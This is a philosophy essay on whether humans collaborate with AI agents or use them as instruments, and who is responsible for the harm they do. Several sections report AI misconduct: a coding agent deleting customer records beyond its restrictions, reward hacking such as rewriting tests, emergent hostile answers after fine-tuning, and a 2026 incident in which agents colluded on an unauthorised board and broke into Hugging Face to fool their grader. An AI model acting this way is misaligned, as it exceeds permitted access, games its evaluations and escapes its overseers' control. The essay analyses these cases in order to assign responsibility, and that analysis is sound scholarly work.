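The Volkswagen case gives a further reason to distinguish triadic agency from joint action. If management's story is true, the managers did not know about the defeat device. Both they and the engineers intended the car to pass, but only the engineers intended to cheat. Johnson and Verdicchio still count the managers, the engineers and the device as part of the agency behind the fraud. Triadic agency can therefore exist when no two members of the triad share an intention to do the thing in question, even if two of them are human.

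The triad may be a good account of how outcomes come about, but it does not show that people collaborate with artefacts. Johnson and Verdicchio write that humans and artefacts "work together". If this means only that both contribute to an outcome, then a bridge also works together with the commuter who crosses it. None of the premises supports the stronger reading, that humans and artefacts act as partners, and the claim that artefacts lack intentions counts against it.

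The choice of exactly three members is also open to question. Arielli's *On Vector Agency* spreads the agency in generative AI over humans, models, data and interfaces. Latour shows that the number of things that seem to be acting depends on what people need to find out. A lecturer barely notices an overhead projector while it works, but when it breaks down, the repairers find lenses, bulbs and other parts, each with its own job. Johnson and Verdicchio say they single out users and designers because they want to know who is responsible.

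### Does the triad hide the people responsible?

In *Moral agency without responsibility*, Fritz, Brandt and colleagues argue that it is harmful to use the word "agency" for people, computer systems and the interaction between them. They see a serious risk that this undermines the search for a responsible person, and would rather call the computer's contribution a "factor" or a "cause". They also argue that a thing can be important to ethics without being a moral agent, as with avalanches and rabid dogs, which cause great suffering but which nobody calls moral or immoral.

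Johnson and Verdicchio reply that the triad is a heuristic for tracing responsibility. Investigators of a mishap can use it to ask what the artefact did, who made it, who wanted it made, and what these people intended. They argue that responsibility stays with humans because its purpose is to motivate people to behave well, and blaming software would do no good. Fritz and colleagues accept much of this. They call Johnson's use of "agency" misleading but not meaningless, and credit her for assigning responsibility only to those who can act intentionally.

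Both sides therefore agree that only people are responsible. They disagree mainly about vocabulary, and Fritz and colleagues have the better case. What Johnson and Verdicchio call causal agency is only causal responsibility. An investigator who calls the defeat device an essential cause of the fraud will ask the same questions as one who calls it part of the agency, and is less likely to suggest that the software was Volkswagen's accomplice.

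The triad is a useful but coarse heuristic. Fritz and colleagues discuss a recruitment program at Amazon that marked down applications containing the word "women's". They list eight candidates for responsibility when a machine-learning system of this kind harms people, including the developers of the algorithm, the data scientists, the people who supplied the training data, the managers who chose the system and the staff who had to use it. Someone looking only for a user and a designer could easily miss the people who supplied the data, who may not have known they were supplying it.

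The criticism that a theory hides people applies better to theories that don't treat the individual members as distinct from the whole. According to Fritz and colleagues, the philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek holds that moral agency, intention and freedom emerge from the interaction between people and technology. They object that this interaction cannot be the source of human freedom if only free people can start it, and that Verbeek's view makes it hard to identify any particular person as responsible.

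Kropp and Renner (2026), in *Automation, Co-Agency, and Distributed Responsibility*, defend a view of this type using the example of Noah, a boy who learned to wash his hands carefully during the COVID-19 pandemic and later developed a compulsion. His family can try a wristband that measures his heart rate variability and skin conductance and gives a gentle signal when his stress rises. Kropp and Renner argue that Noah, the wristband and the therapists exercise "co-agency", and that nobody can attribute responsibility to any one of them separately. They criticise Johnson and Verdicchio for overlooking how often people behave automatically, as Noah did once he could hardly stop washing his hands.

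This criticism shows that people do not always act on intentions, but it does not show that the wristband has intentions. Kropp and Renner also concede that certain actors authorise the introduction of AI, and that none of them is an AI. Somebody chose the wristband, somebody set its thresholds, and the therapists offered it to the family. Johnson and Verdicchio's method would identify these people.

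### Cooperating through the artefact

In Johnson and Verdicchio's description, the user delegates a goal and the designer accepts it. Because both acts happen between people, this suggests a different reading of the same facts, in which designers and users cooperate with each other through the artefact but nobody cooperates with the artefact itself.

In *Developing Plans of Use* (2003), the philosophers Pieter Vermaas and Wybo Houkes argue that using an artefact means carrying out a use plan, a series of actions aimed at a goal, at least one of which involves handling the artefact. The plan for a blow-dryer is to plug it in, switch it on, move it about while rubbing one's hair, switch it off and put it away. Designing is primarily making such a plan and communicating it to users. Designers describe a new object only if the plan needs one that does not yet exist.

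They reconstruct designing as a sequence of steps. The designer wants to contribute to the users' goal and settles on the closest feasible version of it. The designer then works out a plan to achieve it, describes the artefact, checks that the plan and the artefact fit together, and passes the plan on through manuals, training, demonstrations or advertising. When an airport installs explosives detectors, for example, somebody has to teach the staff how to operate them, not just tell them what the detectors are for. Finally, the designer observes what users do and, if they fail to reach the goal, may revise the plan, the artefact or the explanation.

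On this view, even an artefact's function depends on what people have told each other. Houkes and Vermaas (2009), in *Produced to Use*, point out that a car carries people and also pollutes, but only carrying people is its function, because designers chose that role for it in the plan they communicated. This also explains why Volkswagen's drivers do not seem to have taken part in the fraud. They had received a plan for driving a car that met the legal limits, not a plan for cheating a test.

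It also matters whether the user follows the designer's plan. Houkes and Vermaas distinguish proper use, which follows a socially recognised plan, from improvised use. Someone who dries their hair as the manual suggests is doing what the hairdryer's designer hoped to help them do. If they open a paint tin with a screwdriver, they have made a new plan in which the screwdriver's designer has no part.

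Whether designers and users also act *together* depends on the case. Design teams have the best claim, because they usually meet Tuomela's conditions for cooperation. They have a goal that they can divide into parts, and they reach it partly because they jointly intend to. They don't have to agree on everything. At Honda, for example, employees of every rank dispute one another's ideas as equals in meetings called *waigaya*, then leave with an agreed list of who will do what. A client who works closely with such a team can share its intention as well.

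The buyer of a blow-dryer has a much weaker claim to be cooperating with its designer. The designer had users in general in mind and doesn't know this buyer, and the buyer intends to dry their hair, with no thought of doing so jointly with the designer. They are more like a cookery writer and a reader who follows a recipe years later. The writer meant to help and did, but the two did not cook together. So on the mediation reading, makers really cooperate with each other and with their close clients, but have only a thinner relation with most end users.

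It also fits older artefacts better than coding agents. The designer of a blow-dryer worked out in advance nearly everything the user would need to do. The laboratory that built the coding agent gave users only a very general plan, perhaps to state the goal, check the proposed steps and approve them. The agent worked out the rest, including how to reorganise the program. In Vermaas and Houkes's terms, it did a good part of what designers do, since it adopted someone's goal and described a new artefact that would achieve it.

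A supporter of the mediation reading can reply that the laboratory designed the agent to do this, and that the employee followed the laboratory's plan by letting it do so. On this view, the agent is the means by which two groups of people cooperate, as the postal service is for two friends who play chess by letter. But unlike the postal service, which chooses none of the chess moves, the coding agent chose most of the actions, including the one that deleted the customer records.

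## Machines as supervised partners or as instruments

Self-driving cars and coding agents choose much of what they do, unlike a postal service that carries chess moves. Nyholm accepts this but denies that the machines act alone. He thinks they are partners of the people who supervise them. Köhler agrees with nearly all of his description of the machines but concludes that they are instruments.

### Nyholm's ladder of agency

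Much of the earlier writing about robots and responsibility assumed that a machine that makes decisions makes them independently. The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, whom Nyholm quotes, wrote of automated cars that "all agency is entirely transferred to the machine". A 2012 report by the US military's Defense Science Board took the opposite view. It compared machines to soldiers and sailors, none of whom are fully autonomous either, and told commanders that humans supervise every machine to some degree. Nyholm's argument follows the Board:

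1. Automated cars and military robots are agents, because they pursue goals in response to how they represent their surroundings.
2. They do so within rules, and under people who can stop them or take over.
3. People choose the goals.
4. An agent that pursues someone else's goal under that person's supervision is acting together with that person.
5. The machine and its supervisors therefore act together. The supervisors are responsible, because they start, supervise and manage the work and because the machine cannot be responsible for anything.

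The first two steps rely on four levels of agency, which Nyholm defines by what an agent can do rather than what it intends. Each level is "domain-specific", meaning that an agent may reach it in one activity, such as driving, but in no other.

| Level | What the agent does | Automated car | Small child |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Pursues goals on the basis of representations | Yes | Yes |
| Principled | Keeps to rules while pursuing them | Yes | Yes |
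| Supervised and deferential | Keeps to rules while an authority watches who can stop it or take over | Yes | Yes |
| Responsible | Understands criticism of its actions and can defend or change them on principle | No | No |

A footballer who only wants to get the ball in the net exercises basic agency. One who also keeps to the rules exercises principled agency, and a referee supervises the player. Responsible agents can also hear a criticism, reject it and give reasons that others could accept. People who exchange reasons treat each other more or less as equals, whereas a supervisor can give an order without giving reasons.

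The self-driving car navigates to an address using its sensors and an internal model of the road, and its programming makes it follow the traffic rules strictly. The person in the seat can always overrule it, and so can the engineers who monitor its performance and update its software. But it reaches only the third level because it cannot discuss whether it should have pulled out in front of a bus. A small child also reaches only the third level, despite having a much wider range of abilities than the car.

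*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) puts large language models on the same level as the car, and calls it implausible that they understand their reasons for acting in the way that responsibility requires. This view is harder to defend for a coding agent of 2026 than for a car. If an engineer criticises a design the agent has produced, the agent can defend it, or concede the point and change it. Someone who defines agency by what an agent can do must either admit that this comes close to the fourth level, at least within programming, or explain what understanding criticism involves beyond responding to it well.

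### Who starts the task

Nyholm does not think supervision alone makes two agents partners. A child who decides to play with toys is acting individually, even if the parents are watching and could end the game. Suppose instead a parent tells the child to rake leaves and watches to make sure the child does it the way the parent wants. Nyholm calls this collaboration, even if the child does most of the work, because the parent set the goal and regulates how the child pursues it.

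Like the child with the rake, the car serves goals that other people set. The passenger decides to go to the grocery store, while designers and lawmakers set the car's goals about safety and traffic rules. Commanding officers set a military robot's goals, and if it performs badly they will stop using it or ask engineers to change it. Nyholm concludes that the car, unlike the child, cannot act individually at all. This makes it an unusual partner, since people who can do things together can normally also do things alone.

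The test works less well with adults. Suppose a householder hires a gardener to rake the leaves and watches from the window. The householder chose the goal, supervises the work and can stop it, but most people would say the gardener raked the leaves *for* the householder, not *with* the householder. The test can also fail in the other direction. A child who starts a sandcastle alone may end up building it with a parent who joins in, although the castle was the child's idea. Knowing who started a task and who is in charge is therefore not enough to tell whether people are doing it together.

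Cañas (2022) argues in *AI and Ethics When Human Beings Collaborate With AI Agents* that two people who collaborate supervise each other, and that without this "co-supervision" neither shares responsibility for what the other does. In Nyholm's account, only the human supervises. A car would come closer to meeting Cañas's condition if it warned a driver who stopped watching the road and slowed down when the driver ignored the warning.

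### The robbery and the two cars

To show who is responsible in a collaboration, Nyholm imagines an adult and a child robbing a bank. The robbery was the adult's idea, but the child holds the gun and does most of the work. The adult watches and would give orders if necessary. Nyholm thinks the two are collaborating, but that the adult should be held responsible despite doing less of the work, because the adult started and manages the robbery and is the only fully responsible moral agent involved.

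He then applies this to two cases modelled on the crashes of 2016. In the case based on the Tesla, a person rides in a car on autopilot, supervises the driving and would take over if needed. Nyholm holds this person responsible, as Tesla did. In the case based on Google's car, the makers monitor the car's performance and regularly update it to drive as they think it should. Here he holds the makers mainly responsible. He treats military robots the same way. The officers who set a robot's goals are responsible for what it does, and engineers who keep adjusting it to suit the officers may share some of that responsibility.

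The Tesla case depends on the person in the car being able to supervise it. The philosophers Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin, whose work Nyholm discusses, doubt this. They expect accidents with automated cars to be so rare that it would be unfair to demand that people stay attentive enough to step in. Clatterbuck and colleagues point out that developers shift responsibility between themselves and users when they decide how much supervision to expect. If expecting supervision were enough to make users responsible, a manufacturer could pass responsibility to its customers by printing "stay alert" in the manual. Nyholm's account is more plausible if only the supervision that people are able to give counts.

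### Köhler: supervision without a shared intention

Köhler grants that the cars are supervised agents, and he agrees with Nyholm about who is responsible in the robbery and in both car cases. But he rejects the fourth step of the argument, using his example of the passenger who merely uses the car to get home. The passenger can watch the road and take the wheel, so the car is under supervision, but the two share no intention. The engineers in the Google case also share no intention with the car. They want it to drive well, but they need not intend to drive anywhere with it. Köhler argues that the car's taking orders does not change this, since even Shapiro's version for partners under authority requires a shared intention.

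Bieber and Unruh (2025), in *The Potential and Limitations of Artificial Colleagues*, describe collaboration at work much as Köhler does, as acting with others to carry out joint intentions. Their example is two software developers who both intend to deliver a product and who specify, write and test it to that end. They dispute the claim, made in a later paper by Nyholm, written with Jilles Smids, that robots can be good colleagues. They argue that AI systems can provide at best some of the benefits of having colleagues, because these systems lack robust autonomy, an inner life and equal moral and political status.

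Nyholm does not appear to have published a reply to Köhler. He could say that he defines agency by what agents can do, not by what they intend, and that by "collaboration" he means only a division of labour under somebody's authority. But he explains collaborative agency as doing things together with somebody else, and cites Gilbert for the idea. If he adopted the weaker meaning, the householder and the gardener would be collaborating too, and it would be unclear why theories of joint action should be used to decide who is responsible for what a car does.

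Köhler is less convincing in making the stronger claim that most AI systems of the near future will probably be unable to act together with people, because their jobs do not require it. A self-driving car needs little information about its passenger's plans beyond the address. But a coding agent works better if it keeps track of what the user is trying to achieve and fits its own plan to the user's, so its designers have a commercial reason to build in part of what Bratman's account requires. Köhler's argument shows that a supervised machine need not be a partner, but it leaves open whether one could be.

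### Police dogs and other working animals

If the car and the passenger do not act together, something else has to explain why the passenger or the maker is responsible. Köhler proposes that they are responsible because they use the car, or supply it for use, as an instrument. The car can be an instrument even though it is an agent. People ride horses, plough with cattle, keep cats to control pests, and train dogs to guard property and find drugs. These animals are minimal agents that can work under supervision, and norms already exist about who is responsible when one of them does harm.

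Some of the norms require people who breed and train animals for sale to train each animal well enough for its job and make sure that its user can reasonably control it. If the animal is dangerous, they must also train it to reduce the risk, warn the buyer, and make sure that its handlers know how to handle it. Other norms apply to users. For example, police officers who work with attack dogs must know the risks, check that the dog's training suits the task, protect bystanders, and avoid treating the dog in ways that make it more dangerous. Someone who breaks one of these norms is responsible if the dog then hurts somebody.

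Köhler applies these norms to the people who design and use AI systems. He would make the norms stricter, because designers have much more control over an AI system than breeders have over a dog, and because he thinks users can also control it and judge its risks better than handlers can with a dog. The point about designers is persuasive, since a laboratory that finds a fault in its coding agent can correct every copy, and no breeder can do that with dogs. The point about users is more doubtful now than in 2020. Handlers can draw on centuries of experience with dogs and have a fair idea of the worst that one can do, while the employee in the billing example may be using a version of the agent released last month.

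Köhler derives the norms for using instruments from general considerations that also apply to chainsaws: how much control people have, how likely harm is and how bad it would be. The norms therefore do not depend on whether the instrument is an agent. He compares using a dog with using a machine that behaves partly at random, each with a five percent chance of harming a bystander, and sees no moral difference between them that affects responsibility. This is also a reply to Sparrow, who thinks that a weapon's ability to choose its own targets can relieve the officer of responsibility. A police dog also decides, in its way, whom to bite, but people do not excuse its handler for that reason.

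However, using something as an instrument does not rule out acting together with it. A shepherd uses a dog to bring in the sheep, but the dog also watches the shepherd, and the shepherd may move to a different gate depending on where the dog has driven the flock. Arguably, they bring in the sheep together. The instrument account explains why the shepherd is responsible if the dog chases a lamb into the river, but it does not determine whether the two were acting together. Köhler's case against partnership therefore depends entirely on the lack of a shared intention.

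### The robbery as instrument use

Köhler thinks his account also explains the robbery. The adult uses the child for the adult's own goals and is therefore responsible. He admits the case is messier than the car cases. The child has its own goals, so the adult controls the child less than a driver controls an automated car. The child's interests also matter morally, while he thinks current AI systems probably have no such interests.

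The two readings are hard to tell apart because the adult is responsible on both. If the child thinks the robbery is a game, a possibility that Clatterbuck and colleagues raise, the adult and child hardly share an intention to rob a bank. They probably do share one if the child wants the money and planned the getaway with the adult. Most people would blame the adult in either case, provided the child is too young to understand why robbery is wrong. That judgment is therefore no evidence that the two acted together, although Nyholm uses it to introduce his account of collaborative responsibility.

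If the child were instead an adult who knowingly carried the gun, that adult would share the blame with the one who planned the robbery. Partnership normally affects responsibility because it brings in a second person who can bear some of it. If a partner cannot be responsible for anything, the first person is as responsible as if they had used an instrument.

### A machine nobody can predict

Köhler distinguishes two senses in which a machine can be unpredictable. The first is that nobody can tell in advance what it will do, which is true of a chess engine that plays better than any human and does no harm there. The second is that nobody can predict whether or how it will carry out its task. Somebody who sends an armed robot into combat knowing this about it is reckless and responsible for what happens.

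More often the designers have trained and tested the machine until it is reliable but cannot rule out harm altogether, as with even the best-trained attack dog. If something goes wrong, a user who knew about the risk will often be responsible, depending on how large the risk was, how bad the outcome is and whether the designers did their part. If the risk was low enough, the harm was not too serious and everyone took due care, Köhler regards the outcome as an accident for which nobody is responsible.

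Nyholm seems to disagree about this last kind of case. He says there should be no question that the people who put a robot on the battlefield bear significant responsibility for what it does, without adding that they must have been careless. Suppose the laboratory tested its coding agent thoroughly and warned customers about its known faults, the employer limited the agent's access, the employee checked every step of the plan, and the agent still found a way to delete some customer records. For Köhler this may be an accident, but on Nyholm's account the people who started and supervised the job still seem responsible.

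Köhler's verdict is fairer to the employee, but what he calls an accident is a responsibility gap by the definition that List adopts, because a human colleague who got round the restrictions and deleted the records would surely have been responsible. Köhler could answer that well-trained dogs also bite people occasionally, and that nobody sees a philosophical problem in it. That answer is reasonable as long as dogs do only a small part of society's work. But if machines take over much of what people do now, more harms will have no culprit, even if each is an accident in Köhler's sense.

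### A machine nobody can stop

Nyholm limits his account to machines that people can control at least indirectly, by stopping or updating them. If people lost control of an advanced robot, it could no longer count as their collaborator, and he allows that a genuine responsibility gap might then appear. The same might happen if a robot appeared from nowhere on a battlefield and joined the fighting. He thinks it imperative to design cars and weapons that people can control, and he does not want to judge who is responsible for ordinary machines on the basis of possible runaway ones.

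This limit is a problem for the idea that supervision makes people responsible. An engineer who builds a weapon with no off switch supervises it less than one who includes a switch, but is surely more to blame for what it does. Nyholm can reply that the engineer still started the process, but then the engineer is responsible because they started it, not because they collaborated with the weapon.

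The instrument account deals with the missing switch more easily. Köhler defends the account only for supervised agents, but the norms about risk are not restricted to such agents. Releasing a machine that nobody can recall is a reckless way to use it, like letting an attack dog loose in a crowd. The handler is no less responsible once the dog is out of earshot. Only the robot from nowhere remains a puzzle, because nobody used it.

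Many real machines fall between the car with an attentive driver and the weapon without a switch. The coding agent that erased PocketOS's database took only nine seconds, so somebody could have stopped it in principle, but hardly in practice. People can still control such an agent by deciding beforehand what it may access and where to keep the backups, and by changing it afterwards. Köhler expects these precautions of anyone who uses a risky instrument, and they are little like a parent watching a child rake leaves.

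Nyholm's later work gives more attention to responsibility gaps. Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023) discuss the gaps that may arise when hospitals use "black box" AI, whose workings people cannot inspect. They propose that people take responsibility even for things for which they are not, strictly speaking, to blame. In *The Future of Human Responsibility*, Nyholm (2025) considers gaps in praise as well as in blame. In his talk *AI and the Risk of Undermining Human Responsibility*, he describes a significant risk that handing tasks over to AI could disrupt or undermine human responsibility. He had allowed for exceptions in 2017, but he presented them as remote from the machines people were using then. He has also returned to the question of whether AI systems are agents. His chapter on whether to define AI in terms of agency at all opens *Contemporary Debates in the Ethics of Artificial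 Intelligence*, a 2026 volume he edited with Kasirzadeh and Zerilli.

### What the dispute changes

The two philosophers' dispute affects what people have to do to be responsible, even though both hold people responsible and neither holds the machine responsible. A supervisor has to follow what the machine is doing, while a user has to decide whether and how to use it. Buddeberg (2026) explains in *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* that an overseer must understand the system's proposals, know the moral and legal considerations that bear on each decision, and have enough time to weigh them. If nobody can understand why a system reached a result, the overseer cannot justify the result and can at best explain the intentions behind the system's use. The overseer is then hardly supervising the system, but can still answer for the decision to use it.

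The dispute also affects how the people involved are related. Nyholm discusses a car whose owner sends it to the grocery store while its maker determines how it drives. He says the car collaborates with both, and admits it is hard to tell which is more responsible. De Jong (2019), in *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies*, replies that these are two separate collaborations with different goals. The owner and the maker are not on the same team, so nothing makes them jointly responsible, and a gap may remain even when we know who was involved.

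De Jong's objection is less of a problem for the instrument account, which does not require the owner and the maker to be a team. A breeder and a police officer each have their own duties concerning the dog, even if they have never met, so nobody has to show that they shared a project with each other or with the dog. It may still be hard to decide which of them failed, or how much each failure contributed to the harm.

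But calling an AI agent an instrument does not settle whose judgment it should apply. Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish proxies, which copy their user's attitude to risk, from off-the-shelf tools, whose attitude to risk the developer sets or limits. They imagine Nate and Kate each planning a dinner out. Both much prefer a fashionable restaurant that takes no reservations to a mediocre one that does, and both think they have about a 50 percent chance of getting a table at the fashionable one. Nate would take the chance, but Kate would not. Proxies would send them to different restaurants, while a tool with one fixed setting would send them to the same one. If Kate ended up without a table, she could complain that the tool's developer had gambled with her evening. Nate would have less to complain about if his proxy had taken the same gamble, because he would have taken it himself.

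## Whether something that serves others' ends can be a collaborator

A developer who fixes a tool's attitude to risk makes part of Kate's decision for her. Evans, Robbins and Bryson think somebody always has this kind of influence. A person has chosen what a machine's job is for, even if the machine is free to choose how to do it. They call this relationship heteronomy, a word Immanuel Kant used for a will that takes its law from outside itself. They propose it to replace the picture of two equally autonomous agents working together.

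Their argument, as the abstract published by CASSIS presents it, runs roughly like this:

1. Collaborators have similar status, or behave as if they did. They are capable of comparable forms of intentional action, moral agency or moral responsibility.
2. A machine may choose its means, but at least one person always chooses its ends.
3. That person's interests may differ from those of the people who deal with the machine.
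4. Current AI systems are therefore not peers of the people around them, and "collaboration" is a doubtful word for what they do.

### Similar status

Intentional action, moral agency and moral responsibility are very different standards, and who counts as a collaborator depends on which one applies. A five-year-old and a parent who bake a cake both intend to bake it, but only the parent is morally responsible if the kitchen catches fire. If collaborators had to be comparable in responsibility, the two would not be baking together, and Nyholm's parent and child could not collaborate on raking leaves, which few people would accept. If comparable intentional action is enough, the child qualifies, but a coding agent might too, because whether it has the right intentions is largely a question of fact.

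The words "or behave as if" make the premise weaker still. A coding agent that proposes a plan, gives reasons for it and concedes a good objection behaves much like a colleague, whatever goes on inside it. A defender of the premise could answer that both sides have to behave like equals, and that the human usually doesn't. An employee can interrupt the agent mid-sentence without apologising, but would not treat a colleague that way. But then an employee could turn the agent into a collaborator just by always being polite to it.

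Animals are a harder test, because people draw opposite conclusions from the same history. Darling's *The New Breed* uses the long record of people working with animals to imagine robots as collaborators and companions. Köhler cites police dogs and plough cattle to argue that robots are instruments. Nobody thinks a sheepdog has the same status as a shepherd, so the two can be partners only if partnership doesn't require similar status.

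Workplace hierarchy raises a different problem. *Circumscribing Collaboration in Design* defines collaborative activity by equality, co-construction and mutual respect, and raises the question of whether institutional hierarchy is compatible with it. The two should be at least partly compatible, since a trainee architect and the head of the practice can design a school together even though the head can overrule or dismiss the trainee. Evans, Robbins and Bryson can accept this, because their first premise concerns what the parties are capable of, and the trainee is as capable of intention and responsibility as the head. Hierarchy is a bigger problem for their second premise, because employees also work towards ends that somebody else chose.

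### Ends that someone else chose

Suppose it was the employee's manager who wanted faster billing. Then the employee did not choose the end either. If the manager had given the job to two employees, they would still have collaborated on it.

People can collaborate even if, unlike employees, they have no ends of their own in taking on the work, such as paying the rent, and cannot leave. Two conscripts who dig a trench on a sergeant's orders, in a war neither of them wanted, dig it together if each intends that they do and fits their digging to the other's. Bratman's conditions don't restrict where an intention comes from.

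A better reply is that a conscript has other ends, whereas everything a machine aims at comes from someone else. The conscript wants to survive and get home, and can weigh the order to dig a trench against that. This difference affects whether the order can wrong the conscript. But it concerns the rest of the conscript's life, and it is hard to see why it should decide whether two people digging a trench are doing it together.

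It is also doubtful that people choose all of a machine's ends. Bryson defended a version of the claim that they do in *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010), thirteen years before the joint paper. She argues that people determine a robot's goals, whether directly or by specifying its intelligence or how it acquires that intelligence, and that there would be no robots without deliberate human decisions. Robots do depend on such decisions, but this shows only that people cause a machine to have the ends it has. Parents also cause their children to have ends, by bringing them into the world and choosing their schools, and nobody concludes that the parents chose a child's ambition to be a drummer.

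Modern AI systems acquire many of their tendencies by the most indirect of Bryson's routes:

1. Developers set tasks and write a procedure that scores the results.
2. The system attempts the tasks many times, and training makes whatever preceded a good score more likely in future.
3. The procedure measures only some features of a result, so good scores can also reinforce methods that the developers would have rejected.
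4. The system carries these tendencies into new situations, where they may lead to outcomes that nobody wanted.

Developers call it "reward hacking" when a system scores well without doing what the score was meant to measure. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* calls it a common problem in training and evaluations. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a training run in which agents increasingly learned to probe and exploit their surroundings when their intended tools were missing or broken. Some received rewards after doing so, which can reinforce the behaviour. OpenAI's staff had chosen the tasks and rewards, but they had not chosen this behaviour.

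Training can also have effects well outside the task. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then gave hostile answers to some questions unrelated to programming, for example that AI should enslave humans. When the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class, the model did not turn hostile. The hostility was a by-product of training on insecure code that the experimenters had chosen. Still, hostile answers are weak evidence that the model had an end, because it may only have learned to play a character.

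Reward hacking can give an agent an end that neither its developers nor its user chose. Suppose a coding agent rewrites the tests whenever it cannot fix the program. Its developers and user wanted working software, but it acts as if it requires passing tests. A defender of the second premise could say here too that a bad habit is not an end, but we can tell what an agent requires, in List and Pettit's sense, from what it works to bring about.

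### The July 2026 break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI gave a cybersecurity test to tens of thousands of AI agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 of them had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 joined in a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

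Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as prescribed, so they looked for a way to cheat. They also wrongly believed that the grader would check how they had reached their answers. The main motive for the break-in seems to have been to learn how the grading worked so that they could fool it, rather than to steal the answers. Greenblatt's summary (2026) gives this as the most common reason and lists lesser ones, including finding solutions to particular tasks.

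On the simplest reading, this was a means to an end that people had given the agents, rather than a new end. The agents wanted to pass and thought that required fooling the grader, so they wanted to know how it worked. Evans, Robbins and Bryson could accept this, because they allow machines a good deal of independence in choosing means.

But it is less clear that anybody gave the agents the end of passing by any means. Their instructions told them to use one particular weakness in the software and said that other approaches would fail. OpenAI wanted to find out what the agents could do. A student who steals a French exam paper has found a way to pass but not to learn French, which is what the teacher wanted. Similarly, the break-in served the end of passing, which normally goes along with the end people had chosen but in this case did not. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to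 Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports OpenAI's finding that the behaviour had emerged more than two months earlier, which suggests that the agents acquired the tendency in training.

Some of what the agents did is hard to explain even as an attempt to pass. Several risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that would help the others. Some of these thought they had already spoiled their chances and had little to lose, but an agent that cared only about its own grade would still have had little reason to help. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents joined the break-in partly because they expected the research to be broadly useful and partly because they were generally inclined to help their "peers". One researcher suggested that this inclination came from training in which agents had learned to work with other agents. If so, somebody did choose cooperation as an aim, though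 almost certainly not for this purpose.

One way to tell a means from an end is to see whether an agent keeps pursuing it once it is no longer needed. The check that the agents feared did not exist, and within hours of setting up the board they had worked out enough to pass. If someone had told them this and they had stopped, the break-in would have been only a means, but if they had carried on, finding out about the grader or working for the group would have become an end in itself. The transcripts do not show which they would have done, and the investigators had to rely on often unreliable AI agents to read most of them.

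More than 90 percent of the agents that had been active on the board for some hours joined the break-in, but the LessWrong version of the investigation mentions one that judged the activity malicious and stayed out. Its developers had presumably hoped all the agents would do the same.

So "always" is too strong in the second premise. A safer version is that people choose some of a machine's ends and can usually change the others once they notice them. But the break-in doesn't support the idea that having its own ends makes a machine a partner. Pursuing an end that OpenAI's staff had not chosen made the agents worse partners for the staff. The agents' dealings with one another looked much more like a partnership. They divided up the work, one assigned tasks to hundreds of others, and the agent that had started the board handed its notes to a successor with the same task and a larger budget.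 They also had similar status, as the first premise requires. Someone who accepts that premise, and thinks that behaving like collaborators is enough for collaboration, may have to say that the agents collaborated with one another but not with the people testing them.

### Capital, labour and the word "collaboration"

Evans, Robbins and Bryson also object to the word on economic grounds. They describe AI in the workplace as mainly an extension of capital (what a firm owns and uses to produce things), not of labour (the work that people sell to it). If the company in the billing example hires a second programmer, the newcomer has wages to lose and may back the first one's demand for a pay rise. If it licenses a coding agent instead, the company may be able to do without the first programmer.

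Bryson's earlier chapter gives the example of an unstaffed railway station. It works well on most days and may even sell tickets in more languages than a small rural station with staff would. But when the six o'clock train on a Sunday morning fails to stop, nobody is there to apologise and find the passengers a taxi to the airport. The company saves on wages but also lowers the standard of service people can expect, from what a reasonable person could do to what the machine can do. Calling the ticket machine a member of staff would make this drop in standards harder to notice.

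Even so, the machine and the employee may still act together. A consultant hired by management to study a department might write a report with staff who will lose their jobs because of it. They wrote it together, which is why the staff will feel betrayed. Different interests prevent a shared intention only when they lead one side to plan something incompatible with the other side's plans, as when Bratman's traveller means to trick a companion onto a train.

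Ownership is also a poor guide to what a machine can do. A self-employed programmer who pays for the same coding agent has no employer whose interests might conflict with theirs, but the agent plans and revises just as it does in an office. If the programmer collaborates with it, the employee might too. In a much grimmer case, slaveholders counted enslaved people as capital, but those people were no less able to build a barn together. Whether something is capital determines who profits from its work and who can dispose of it, which are good reasons to worry about AI at work but not to deny that it takes part in joint action.

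An account of collaboration can still include the employer's role. Cañas argues that each party to a collaboration may act correctly while their combined actions lead to a wrong outcome. On this view, people should judge the collaboration as a whole, starting with whether its design lets each party monitor the other properly. At work, someone in charge usually designs the collaboration. An employer who gives staff a coding agent but no time to check what it does has designed a bad collaboration, even if the agent and the staff each do their part well.

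The last objection is that the word "collaboration" is in tension with transparency. Evans, Robbins and Bryson suggest that transparency and respect for human dignity may require a sharp distinction between real peers and "faux" ones. For example, people expect some loyalty and discretion from a co-worker, so an employee might complain about the manager to an AI "co-worker" whose records the manager can read. Experiments are needed to show how far labels change people's behaviour. Advait Sarkar adds that the word takes credit away from the people whose labour the machine depends on.

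But "tool" can mislead too. People expect a hammer to serve whoever is holding it, so an employee who thinks of the agent as a tool may assume that it works for them alone. The employee needs to know who set the agent's goals, who can change them and who sees its records. A company could explain or withhold this information whichever word it uses.

Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, propose a more general rule that designers should make AI systems provoke reactions in users that reflect the systems' real moral status. For a machine without moral status, the rule matches Bryson's view that robots should not look human where this is avoidable and that owners should have access to the program as well as to the friendly interface. Bryson doesn't mind if people name their robots or pet them, as long as most people understand that robots are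 machines. But if a machine did have moral status, the rule would also make it wrong to design it to seem like a mere appliance.

### Whether being designed matters in itself

Evans, Robbins and Bryson ask in their title whether people collaborate with what they *design*, which suggests that being designed might itself rule out being a collaborator. Bryson's earlier chapter comes closest to saying so. Its title is more provocative than its thesis. By "slaves" Bryson means "servants you own", not people you own, and makes four claims:

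- Having servants is good and useful, provided that nobody is dehumanised.
- A robot can be a servant without being a person.
- It is right and natural for people to own robots.
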